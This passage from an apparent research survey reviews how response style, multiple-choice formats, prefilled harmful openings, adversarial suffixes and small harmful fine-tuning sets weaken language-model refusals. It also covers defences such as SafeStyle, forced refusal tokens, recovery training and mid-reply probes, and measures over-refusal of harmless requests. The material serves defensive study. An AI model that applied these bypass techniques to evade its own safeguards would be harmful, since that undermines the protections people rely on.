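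However, some of the removed words affected content as well as style. One shortened request lost a condition about tools and its demand for detailed instructions. A phrase like "rename photos" is also less clearly a request than "write a script that renames photos", so a model may reply vaguely, and a grader is less likely to call a vague reply harmful.

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in the opposite direction, adding six fixed style instructions, one at a time, to each of 50 bare intents. The table gives the average rise in ASR across the 36 models, in percentage points.

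| List | Poem | News story | Legal document | Shakespearean English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 5.1 | 28.7 | 3.5 |

Asking for a list, the paper's standard example, raised the attack success rate (ASR) by less than one request in 50 on average. Shakespearean English raised the ASR in 31 models, but a legal format did so in only 16. The effect therefore depends heavily on the style requested, and some of it may come from graders misjudging replies written as fiction. Because "create a list to" also turns a bare phrase into a full request, the small effect for lists suggests that this change adds little by itself.

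### Attention and familiar phrases

To find out why some models had more inflation than others, the researchers looked at attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For each request they calculated

attention difference = average attention to style tokens − average attention to intent tokens

across all layers, before the model began its reply. They did this for every model except GPT-4o mini, whose internals are not public. Models that paid relatively more attention to the style words tended to have more inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (p = 0.006), where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Mistral models were generally highest on both measures.

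The correlation disappeared on XSTest and MedSafetyBench. On XSTest, models refused nearly everything, with an average ASR of 3%, so there was little to explain. The MedSafetyBench result counts more against the attention explanation, because nearly every model had inflation there and attention still did not predict how much. Inflation was slightly higher with longer and more complex style phrases, but length and complexity each accounted for less than 2% of the variation between requests. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference.

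The second correlate is how often a style phrase's word pairs occur in the training data. Xiao and colleagues counted these pairs in OLMo's published instruction-tuning data. Pairs from phrases that led to inflation in OLMo models were more common than pairs from phrases in requests that the models still refused.

Neither correlation establishes a cause. A model that is about to write a list has to draw on the word "list", so attention to style could result from the decision to answer. The models also come from a few families whose members share training data and methods, so they are weaker evidence than 35 independent models would be. Word pairs that are common in OLMo's data are probably common everywhere, and they may work because they are clear, ordinary ways to ask for something, whether or not OLMo saw them in training. Separating these explanations requires changing the training data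 and holding the rest fixed.

### Tuning a model on one style

Xiao and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on sets of harmless instructions that covered the same subjects but differed in the form of the request and the answer. They started from 1,000 instructions, none of which involved lists or poems, and rewrote each one with its style removed, as a request for a list, and as a request for a poem. The style phrase came either at the beginning or at the end. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded any that touched on safety. They then tested each copy on 2,134 harmful requests in every style and repeated each experiment three times.

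All the training raised the attack success rate (ASR), though the original, varied instructions raised it least. Training on lists raised it most overall, and some of that effect spread to requests in other styles. ASR rose further, and sharply, when harmful requests used the style the model had trained on. This further rise was clear by the first checkpoint, after about 400 examples. It was much smaller when the training data included more instructions without the style, and the position of the style phrase hardly mattered. The pattern was the same for news stories and legal documents.

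A further control tested whether the model had only learned a trigger phrase. After training on "create a list to", the model also became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Its vulnerability increased considerably less for requests that shared the phrase's wording but did not ask for a list, so the model had mostly responded to what the phrase meant.

The general rise is the common side effect of harmless fine-tuning that Cao and colleagues also measured. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 harmless instructions were enough to cause it. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the attack success rate, in one condition from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the rate stayed above 52% in every condition. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) links narrower training data to a greater loss of safety, which could explain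 why a set containing only lists did more harm than a varied one. But narrowness alone cannot explain why a model tuned on lists became especially vulnerable to list requests and one tuned on poems to poem requests.

With 10,000 training examples instead of 1,000, tuning on news stories gave Llama a weakness specific to that style. Its ASR rose by 34.2 points on harmful requests for news stories, but by only 0.8 points on the benchmarks' original wording. Tuning on legal documents removed most of the model's refusals whatever the style, raising ASR by 56.7 points on harmful requests for legal documents and by 52.3 points on the original wording.

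### Safety examples in a matching style

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many harmless list requests comes to associate lists with harmlessness. Bayes' rule makes the idea concrete, although a model need not calculate anything of the kind. When a request arrives in a certain style, the odds that it is harmless are multiplied by

P(style | harmless) / P(style | harmful)

Suppose that all the harmless requests in the training data ask for lists, but only one harmful request in 20 does. A list format is then 20 times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones, so it looks like strong evidence that a request is safe. If all the harmful requests ask for lists too, the format carries no information.

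Their defence, SafeStyle, brings the ratio closer to 1. It adds 50 safety examples to the fine-tuning data, each a harmful request with a refusal, reworded to match the style of the other examples. For real datasets with mixed styles, GPT-4o extracts the style phrases and works common word pairs from them into the safety examples.

The researchers compared SafeStyle with no defence and with five alternatives. One added the same kind of safety examples in their original, varied styles, and another paraphrased them to resemble the training data. The others added a safety prompt at the time of use, froze the layers most involved in safety, or limited how far training could change the first tokens of a reply. The table shows how many percentage points ASR changed after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, for three of the seven conditions. ASR was measured on harmful requests in the same style as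 the training data.

| Model | Safety examples | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | +26.9 | +29.1 | +39.7 | +70.5 | −6.0 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Varied styles | +4.4 | +8.0 | +22.6 | +44.5 | −13.7 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SafeStyle | −0.7 | −5.2 | −6.0 | −6.4 | −50.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
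| Llama 3.1 8B | Varied styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | +7.5 | +28.2 | +1.6 | +43.7 | +16.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Varied styles | −1.1 | +19.4 | −6.7 | +5.8 | +11.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | SafeStyle | −3.8 | −0.6 | −14.1 | −4.7 | −10.5 | −3.0 |

With SafeStyle, the attack success rate never rose above its level before fine-tuning. Matching the style helped most where varied safety examples had failed, as they had for poems, and for legal documents on Qwen. For lists on Llama, the varied examples already worked nearly as well as the style-matched ones.

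SafeStyle also did best on two real instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, though its lead over the varied examples was often small there (0.8 points for Llama on Dolly). Its average safety rank across all 24 combinations of model and training data was 1.04, so it came first in 23 and second in one. The models still learned the requested styles about as well as under most other defences. The test of style learning used ordinary instructions, so it would hardly detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

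Xiao and colleagues also tested styles absent from the training data, using Llama tuned on either news stories or legal documents. They report a single average over all six styles, including the one used in training. Combining this with the figures above gives a rough average for the other five styles, if both sets of results come from comparable training runs.

| Training style | Safety examples | Change in that style | Average over six styles | Implied average over the other five |
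|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | None | +34.2 | +1.6 | −4.9 |
| News | Varied styles | +4.5 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| News | SafeStyle | −8.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Legal | None | +56.7 | +56.3 | +56.2 |
| Legal | Varied styles | +9.6 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Legal | SafeStyle | −8.6 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

SafeStyle has a better overall average than the varied examples in both cases, and the paper concludes that its protection extends to unseen styles. By this calculation, however, its advantage comes entirely from the style it trained on. In the other five styles it kept ASR at about its original level, preventing the collapse that legal training would otherwise have caused, but varied safety examples did slightly better. A developer who knows which style a fine-tuned model will learn has good reason to match the safety examples to it, but varied examples may be safer for styles nobody anticipated. The tests used plain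 harmful requests with a style phrase, so they don't show how well SafeStyle resists optimised suffixes or persuasion.

### Answering with a single letter

A multiple-choice question restricts the form of the answer much more than a request for a list does. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (November 2026) examined what this restriction does inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They also made a second version of each question without the answer options.

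When the models had to answer in their own words, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the prompt listed multiple-choice answers and told them to reply with a letter, both almost never refused. Their accuracy in this format was about the same on the questions they usually refused as on the rest, so they could have answered the questions they refused.

The researchers then separated the effect of the options from that of the instruction. They took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with "I", which is a good sign of refusal because it opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals to the open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. When Llama saw the question and its options without further instructions, this probability was about 0.5. Telling the model that the question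 was multiple choice barely changed it, but telling the model to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05. The effect was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

The multiple-choice format also changed Llama's activations. On questions that the model usually refused, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless requests. Llama's choice of letter emerged within a few middle layers, whereas signs of refusal on open questions built up gradually over many. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in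 the same layers had little effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the increase was small and the model still usually gave a letter. In Qwen, the format changed activations only weakly, and disabling such heads did not restore refusal.

The result shows a limit of treating the model's decision whether to comply as separate from the wording of its reply. A user's formatting instruction is part of the prompt x, so it can change P(d | x), the chance that the model complies, as well as how the reply looks. An instruction to answer with one letter is an extreme case because it leaves no room for an ordinary refusal.

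A reply that gives only the letter of an option is also of very little use to an attacker. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did not count such replies as successes. They tested multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful and none allowed the model to decline. Across 14 models tested in Chinese, the average share of replies with concrete harmful detail rose from 4.7% for open questions to 53.4% when the models had to choose an option and explain it. Adding an option to refuse brought the attack success rate close to zero for several of the more capable models.

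### Side effects of a shorter style

Fine-tuning for a response style can also change behaviour unrelated to harmful requests. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, September 2026) reports the results of training Qwen3.8-27B on 519 short, plain Korean answers. The share of replies containing bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median reply length fell from well over 1,000 characters to 152.

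Han then gave the model 8,139 questions from a Korean benchmark of social bias. The questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct reply was that the answer was unknown. The original model gave some other answer 18.6% of the time. Three training runs on the short style raised this rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though only one of the three increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. Three runs that used the same prompts with the original long answers as targets lowered it by 1.5 points. The 2.3-point gap between the two groups is better established, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6. The form of the training answers therefore affected how often the model gave a definite answer when the correct reply was "unknown".

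To separate length from the rest of the style, Han cut the long answers down to the length of the short ones. Models trained on these fell between the other two groups, with an average change of −0.5 points. But the cuts also removed many clarifying questions and expressions of doubt, and the trained models still wrote long replies. A fourth set of training answers was short but kept the expressions of doubt. Its three runs gave changes of −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, too scattered to support any explanation. The results don't support either length or the rewritten style as the single cause.

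Answer length explained more of a second change, in how often the models included required investment warnings. The short-style model included them about 22 percentage points less often than the original. When Han told both models how long to make their answers, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Shorter answers have less room for warnings. Han did not test refusal of harmful requests, so the study supports only the general point that training on style can change decisions as well as wording.

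### Benchmark phrasing and transfer

A benchmark usually phrases each request in one way and gives it to every model. If that phrasing affects models differently, it also affects comparisons between them. For two models A and B,

ASR(A) − ASR(B) = difference on bare intents + difference in inflation

Suppose models A and B both answer 10% of bare harmful requests, but a benchmark's phrasing adds 15 percentage points for A and 2 for B. The benchmark would then show 25% for A and 12% for B, making A look about twice as vulnerable. Given the family rankings that Xiao and colleagues found, such a benchmark would make Mistral models look less safe relative to Llama and Gemma than they would if the same intents were tested without the style. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two best-known collections they tested, are also common in research on transfer. For example, Yang and colleagues used HarmBench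 for their transfer tables.

Chen and colleagues found that a multiple-choice format can weaken refusal in some models. Given open questions in Chinese, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 looked almost equally safe, with ASRs of 1.0% and 0.0%. When the models had to choose a harmful option and explain it, those rates rose to 31.0% and 72.3%, while GPT-5's was only 1.7%. If we treat the format as an attack developed on GPT-4o, its transfer ratio is 2.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.05 for GPT-5.

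Further changes in wording reversed the ranking of two models. When asked to choose and explain, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 78.0%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-Max. When the question also asked for a concrete procedure, Llama's rate fell to 6.0% and Qwen3-Max's to 20.3%. These differences may not come from stylistic habits, since the models also differ in safety training and ability, but a researcher who tested only one format would have been wrong about which model was more vulnerable under the other.

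Meade and colleagues subtracted each model's ASR without an attack from its ASR under attack. This removes the effect of the request's phrasing only if that effect is the same in both cases. That is plausible for a suffix attack, which leaves the original request in place. But a role-play attack often rewrites the whole request and may drop the phrase that raised the ASR without an attack. The subtraction then makes the attack look weaker than it is, especially on the models most sensitive to the phrase.

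Xiao and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for core intents alone and for the same intents in several common styles. A transfer study could follow this recommendation by developing a jailbreak on one model and testing it on others with every version of each request. If the ranking of target models changed with the version, part of the apparent transfer would be due to the benchmark's wording.

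## Defences that depend on the first words of a reply

SafeStyle tries to stop a model from treating the format of a request as a sign of safety. Many other defences work on the reply, especially its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) supplied the argument behind most of them. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and they call this "shallow" alignment. A model trained this way is safe only as long as its reply starts like one of its usual refusals.

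### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave these answers to both versions of each model and compared the versions' probabilities for the next token at every position. If c is the request together with the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, the KL divergence at position k is

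KLₖ = Σ P_chat(v | c) × ln [P_chat(v | c) / P_base(v | c)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two versions agree completely. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few positions than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

A refusal opening also sharply reduced harmful replies from models without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer can therefore make a model pass an ordinary safety test just by making it more likely to open with a few refusal phrases.

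Standard training does little to teach a model to refuse after the first words of a reply. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Preference optimisation on the model's own replies has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

The product rule for replies shows why this is fragile. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer, then

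P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of the answer | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. If the second factor stays high, anything that gets the model past h₁ also gets the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the reply themselves, which some commercial services also allow. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Adversarial suffixes and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness by making a compliant opening likely. Six fine-tuning steps on 100 harmful examples raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens.

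The KL comparison does not separate safety from style, though. If the opening reveals whether the model complies or refuses, the divergence over the opening splits into two parts:

KL(opening) = KL(decision) + Σ P_chat(d | x) × KL(wording, given d)

Suppose the chat model always refuses a request and the base model refuses it 20% of the time. The decision to refuse then contributes ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the divergence between them. If the chat model always refuses with "I cannot" and the base model uses that phrase in 5% of its refusals, the wording contributes another ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Nearly two thirds of the divergence would come from the response-style prior. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that chat training narrows a model's range of openings in general, so some of the peak in divergence at the start of a reply would probably appear even without safety training. The experiments with forced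 openings avoid this problem because they measure whether the replies were harmful.

### Forcing the model to start like a refusal

If a refusal opening makes even a base model look safe, the simplest defence is to supply one. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) forced only the first token. They collected 72 refusals from a model, recorded the first token of each, and then made every reply start with one of those tokens, chosen in proportion to its frequency. For Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the token was always "I". For Llama 2 7B Chat, it was "I" in 87.5% of cases and otherwise "As" or "It". Refusals by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also always began with "I", but Gu and colleagues tested the defence only on four small open models.

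Harmless requests get the same first token, so the defence needs a word that can also start a helpful answer, such as "I'm glad you asked". How much it helps depends on the model's habits. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reply complies once "I" is in place is

P(comply | "I") = P(comply) × P("I" | comply) / [P(comply) × P("I" | comply) + P(refuse) × P("I" | refuse)]

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model comply 90% of the time, and the model begins 95% of its refusals but only 5% of its compliant replies with "I". Forcing the reply to begin with "I" lowers the probability of compliance to 32%. If the model instead begins 40% of its compliant replies with "I", the probability falls only to 79%.

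Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from 78.5% to 8.0% on Vicuna, from 50.8% to 15.0% on Qwen2.5 and from 11.0% to 1.0% on Llama 2. It did worst against ReNeLLM's disguised requests, which still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna. In one failure, the model responded to a code-completion request with "I have enhanced the code" and went on to give harmful content. The formula predicts this kind of failure, because the disguise made "I" a natural way to start a compliant reply.

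These success rates come from checking replies against a list of refusal phrases, which could favour a defence that makes replies start in a standard way. But the harmfulness scores GPT-4 gave the replies mostly fell as well, and two people who read 50 supposedly safe replies from each model found no harmful continuations.

Gu and colleagues also tried forcing replies to start with the neutral word "Hi". Against PAIR, this lowered the ASR on Vicuna from 88% to 46%, while a refusal token lowered it to 6%. About half of the protection on Vicuna therefore came from replacing the reply's usual first word. On Llama 2, "Hi" left the ASR at 18%, while a refusal token lowered it to zero.

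The defence added about 2% to the response time. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the defence raised over-refusal by at most two percentage points on three models, but from 12.0% to 20.8% on Gemma 2. The share of programming problems solved fell from 72.0% to 63.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 58.5% to 51.8% for Gemma 2, even after a program had removed the extra introductory text. Gu and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on programming as marginal. On Llama 2, the quality score for ordinary answers fell by about 1.5% when the defence forced one token of the refusal and 23.5% when it forced four.

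Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested a fixed refusal opening on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no safety training. Refusals of AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 17.5% to 97.7%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10% to 29% on JailbreakBench and from 11.0% to 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard.

Their own method, AlignBeam, mixes in token probabilities from a small safety-trained model for the first few tokens of the reply, usually six, and a third model picks the safest of three candidates. This took about five times as long as ordinary generation and did only slightly better on harmless requests, refusing 26.0% and 22.3% of them in the same two collections.

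AlignBeam's results also show the limits of controlling how a reply opens. A mathematics model from DeepSeek wrote a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues had to extend the mixing to 20 tokens. Across five models, the method raised the refusal rate by an average of 53.4 percentage points on AdvBench's plain requests, but by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%, on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The helper can supply a refusal opening only when it detects that the request is harmful.

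Another defence protects the opening of a reply during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. With the penalty, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced an ASR of 4.6% rather than 88.9% on Llama 2, and 1.9% rather than 81.6% on Gemma. The models still learned new tasks about as well, although Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics reached 37.4% rather than 41.7%. The penalty preserves the original refusals, so there is no reason to expect it to help when an attacker writes the opening.

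### Training refusals deeper into the reply

Qi and colleagues' more ambitious remedy was to teach a model to recover. Each training example contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The loss is

−ln P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

so the model learns to break off and refuse. In half of the examples k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was between 1 and 100. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with the model's own answers to harmless instructions to preserve its normal behaviour. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

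| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forty tokens in place | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training helped against all three kinds of attack and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. It helped less against suffixes than against forced openings, probably because the training examples contained harmful openings but no optimised suffixes.

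Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combined recovery examples with a second objective that lowers the probability of harmful answers. Their best version also gave more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) with forced openings fell from 54.7% to 7.1% with recovery training alone and to 3.4% with the full method. Against attacks spread over several turns, the ASR fell only from 52.1% to 51.1% and 44.7%, respectively. The training data contained no long conversations, and an attacker who leads up to a request gradually doesn't need to force the reply's opening words.

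Zhao and colleagues also repeated the KL comparison and found that recovery training changed the model's probabilities much more evenly along the reply than DPO, whose changes were still concentrated in the first few tokens. So preference training alone does not seem to produce deep refusals.

The order of the training examples can affect how deep DPO reaches. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard. A pair is easy if, before training, the model's own answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. They trained in three stages of increasing difficulty, adding harder pairs gradually within each stage and measuring progress against the model from the previous stage. They tested this on versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B whose safety training had been removed.

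For each token yₜ of an unsafe answer, they measured how far training had suppressed it:

δ(t) = ln P_before(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln P_after(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

KL divergence compares two models over every possible next token, whereas δ(t) covers only the unsafe token. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are nats, the typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

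Those numbers overstate the practical gains. Suppression is measured on one particular unsafe answer, and a model can avoid that wording and still give a harmful answer in different words. With forced openings, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3 and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero under the curriculum.

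Later tests found that recovery training moved the point of failure further into the reply without removing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) made models begin their replies with much longer openings, taken from harmful answers by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to misbehave. With 500-token openings, models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the protection. After 50 steps on ordinary instructions, the refusal rate of a Gemma 2 model with recovery training fell from 90% to about 10% with a 100-token opening.

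### Checking for harm as the model writes

Zhang and colleagues' own defence leaves the model unchanged and checks its reply at regular intervals. Every chat model's input contains a marker, normally just before the reply, that signals the start of the model's turn. For each check, the defence copies the text so far and adds the marker again, so that the model starts a new turn with its unfinished answer in view. If a refusal appears within the next 20 tokens, the system shows that refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

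This works because models refuse mostly at the start of a turn, and the defence starts a new turn at each check. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, most of the well-aligned models still refused more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens with the defence, compared with less than 25% after a 100-token opening without it. Gemma 2 9B refused less often, between 79% and 94% of the time depending on the set of requests.

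A second version reads the model's activations at the inserted marker instead of waiting for the model to write a refusal. It passes them to a linear probe trained to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. On Gemma 2, the probe caught at least 99.7% of the harmful answers at 500 tokens, and it stayed close to 100% across the open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This was true even of a distilled DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given a new turn. As in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the activations contained information about harm that the model's behaviour did not reflect.

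The comparison with recovery training is slightly uneven. For models without the new defence, Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a later or unusually worded refusal. For the probe, they counted a warning as a refusal. These different methods could exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between 40% and nearly 100%.

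The probe also worked well against ordinary jailbreaks, lowering the ASR on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2% across four attacks. Recovery training did little against some of the same attacks. For example, AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests with the training and 92% without it. The probe gave false alarms on only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, but it cannot undo the model's own refusals, and Gemma 2 refused 14.0% of those requests without the probe.

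Each probe check takes about as long as generating one more token, or roughly 25 milliseconds. If the model writes 20 tokens for each check instead, it generates up to 20% more tokens when the system checks every 100 tokens and up to 80% more when it checks every 25. Less frequent checks require less computation but let more harmful text reach the user before the system stops it. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which outside customers of a closed model do not have. Output filters do not need this access, but a separate model has to read the whole reply, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens.

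### Learning a phrase or learning a reason

Defences that strengthen a refusal opening tend to raise over-refusal, and stock phrases in the training data may be part of the cause. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each refusal in a safety dataset into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that followed. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests Llama 3.1 8B complied with, for both harmful requests and harmless ones worded to sound dangerous.

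| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| One of 15 refusal phrasings, then reason | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

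Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different phrasings reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 61% to 45%, and training on only the reasons for refusing reduced it to 29%. Reasons that named the requested act reduced it further. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly in some conditions. "Thank you for asking!", which contains no refusal, was almost as damaging as the stock phrase, so the problem seems to come largely from starting every safety answer the same way.

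The training loss suggests why. For an answer made up of a phrase and a reason, it is

L = −ln P(phrase | x) − ln P(reason | x, phrase)

A model can lower the first term by learning which requests the phrase follows, and a word such as "shoot" may be enough to tell. Once the phrase is in place, the model is committed to refusing, so the second term does little to teach it to distinguish shooting a person from shooting a photograph. Without the phrase, even the first words of the answer depend on what is wrong with the request. Varying the phrase makes the shortcut less regular but doesn't remove it, which fits the intermediate results for the 15 phrasings.

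Kim and Kim looked for this shortcut by adding the stock refusal only to training answers about one of five words, such as "money" or "shoot". Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" was 88% after training on reasons alone and 72% when the phrase was added to answers about "shoot". It stayed at 88% or higher when the phrase was added to answers about one of the other words. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase was added to answers about "money" but also fell to 42% when it was added to answers about any of the other words. With only 50 requests per word, that six-point difference is three replies.

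Learning reasons helped the models judge harmless requests more accurately but did not make them more resistant to jailbreaks. Across four collections of adversarial requests, Llama complied 20% of the time after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on stock refusals with reasons. Mistral 7B's rates were 15% and 16%.

Kim and Kim used a language model as the grader instead of a phrase list, which could miss refusals that contain no stock phrase, such as "It is highly illegal and dangerous".

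*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also puts reasons before refusals, but for a different purpose. The researchers accept that the start of a reply largely determines the rest, and use those first words to make the model's decision explicit. Each reply begins with a short assessment of what the user wants, then states a decision to comply or refuse, then gives the answer. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision at the end of a conversation fits whether that conversation is known to be harmful or harmless.

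This defence did much better against gradual attacks than Zhao and colleagues' training had, although the two studies used different models and tests. The average share of safe replies on five multi-turn benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. On conversations written by human attackers, only 58.5% of Llama's replies were safe. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another set of harmless requests, both models afterwards refused more than half.

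Stating a reason first is therefore not enough to prevent over-refusal. Ma and colleagues' reward scores the decision but not the assessment before it, so a model could still learn to decide from superficial clues. Their method also makes every reply longer by adding an assessment.

### Three kinds of generalisation

A defence can generalise to other model families, to openings its designers did not anticipate, or to attackers who know about it and adapt. Success at one does not imply success at the others. The table summarises the main tests.

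| Defence | Other model families | Unfamiliar openings | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced refusal token (Gu and colleagues) | Four models, with the token estimated for each | The defence fixes the first token; later tokens tested only through attacks | Suffixes that assume the forced token, developed on Llama 2 |
| Fixed refusal opening (Chawla and colleagues) | One base model | None in the main results | None in the main results |
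| Recovery training (Qi and colleagues) | Llama 2 at first; others later tested Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | Strong at 40 tokens, weak at 500 | Standard attacks only |
| Recovery training with a second objective (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | Strong at 3 to 25 tokens | Standard attacks only |
| Curriculum training (Kumar and colleagues) | Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 | Forced openings still worked 15% to 29% of the time | Two attacks that adjust to the trained model |
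| Checks during the reply (Zhang and colleagues) | Several, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss | Strong up to 2,500 tokens with the probe | Fine-tuning of the model, but no attack on the probe |
| Reasons without stock refusals (Kim and Kim) | Four base models | None in the main results | Standard jailbreak collections only |
| Explicit decision first (Ma and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | None in the main comparison | Existing multi-turn benchmarks |

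Most of these defences worked on more than one model family, but usually only after the researchers had fitted them to each model. For each new model, Gu and colleagues estimate a new token, Zhang and colleagues need a probe for its activations, and the training methods have to be repeated. The evidence shows that the methods transfer, but not that a defence fitted to one model would protect another, or the same model after an update had changed its refusals.

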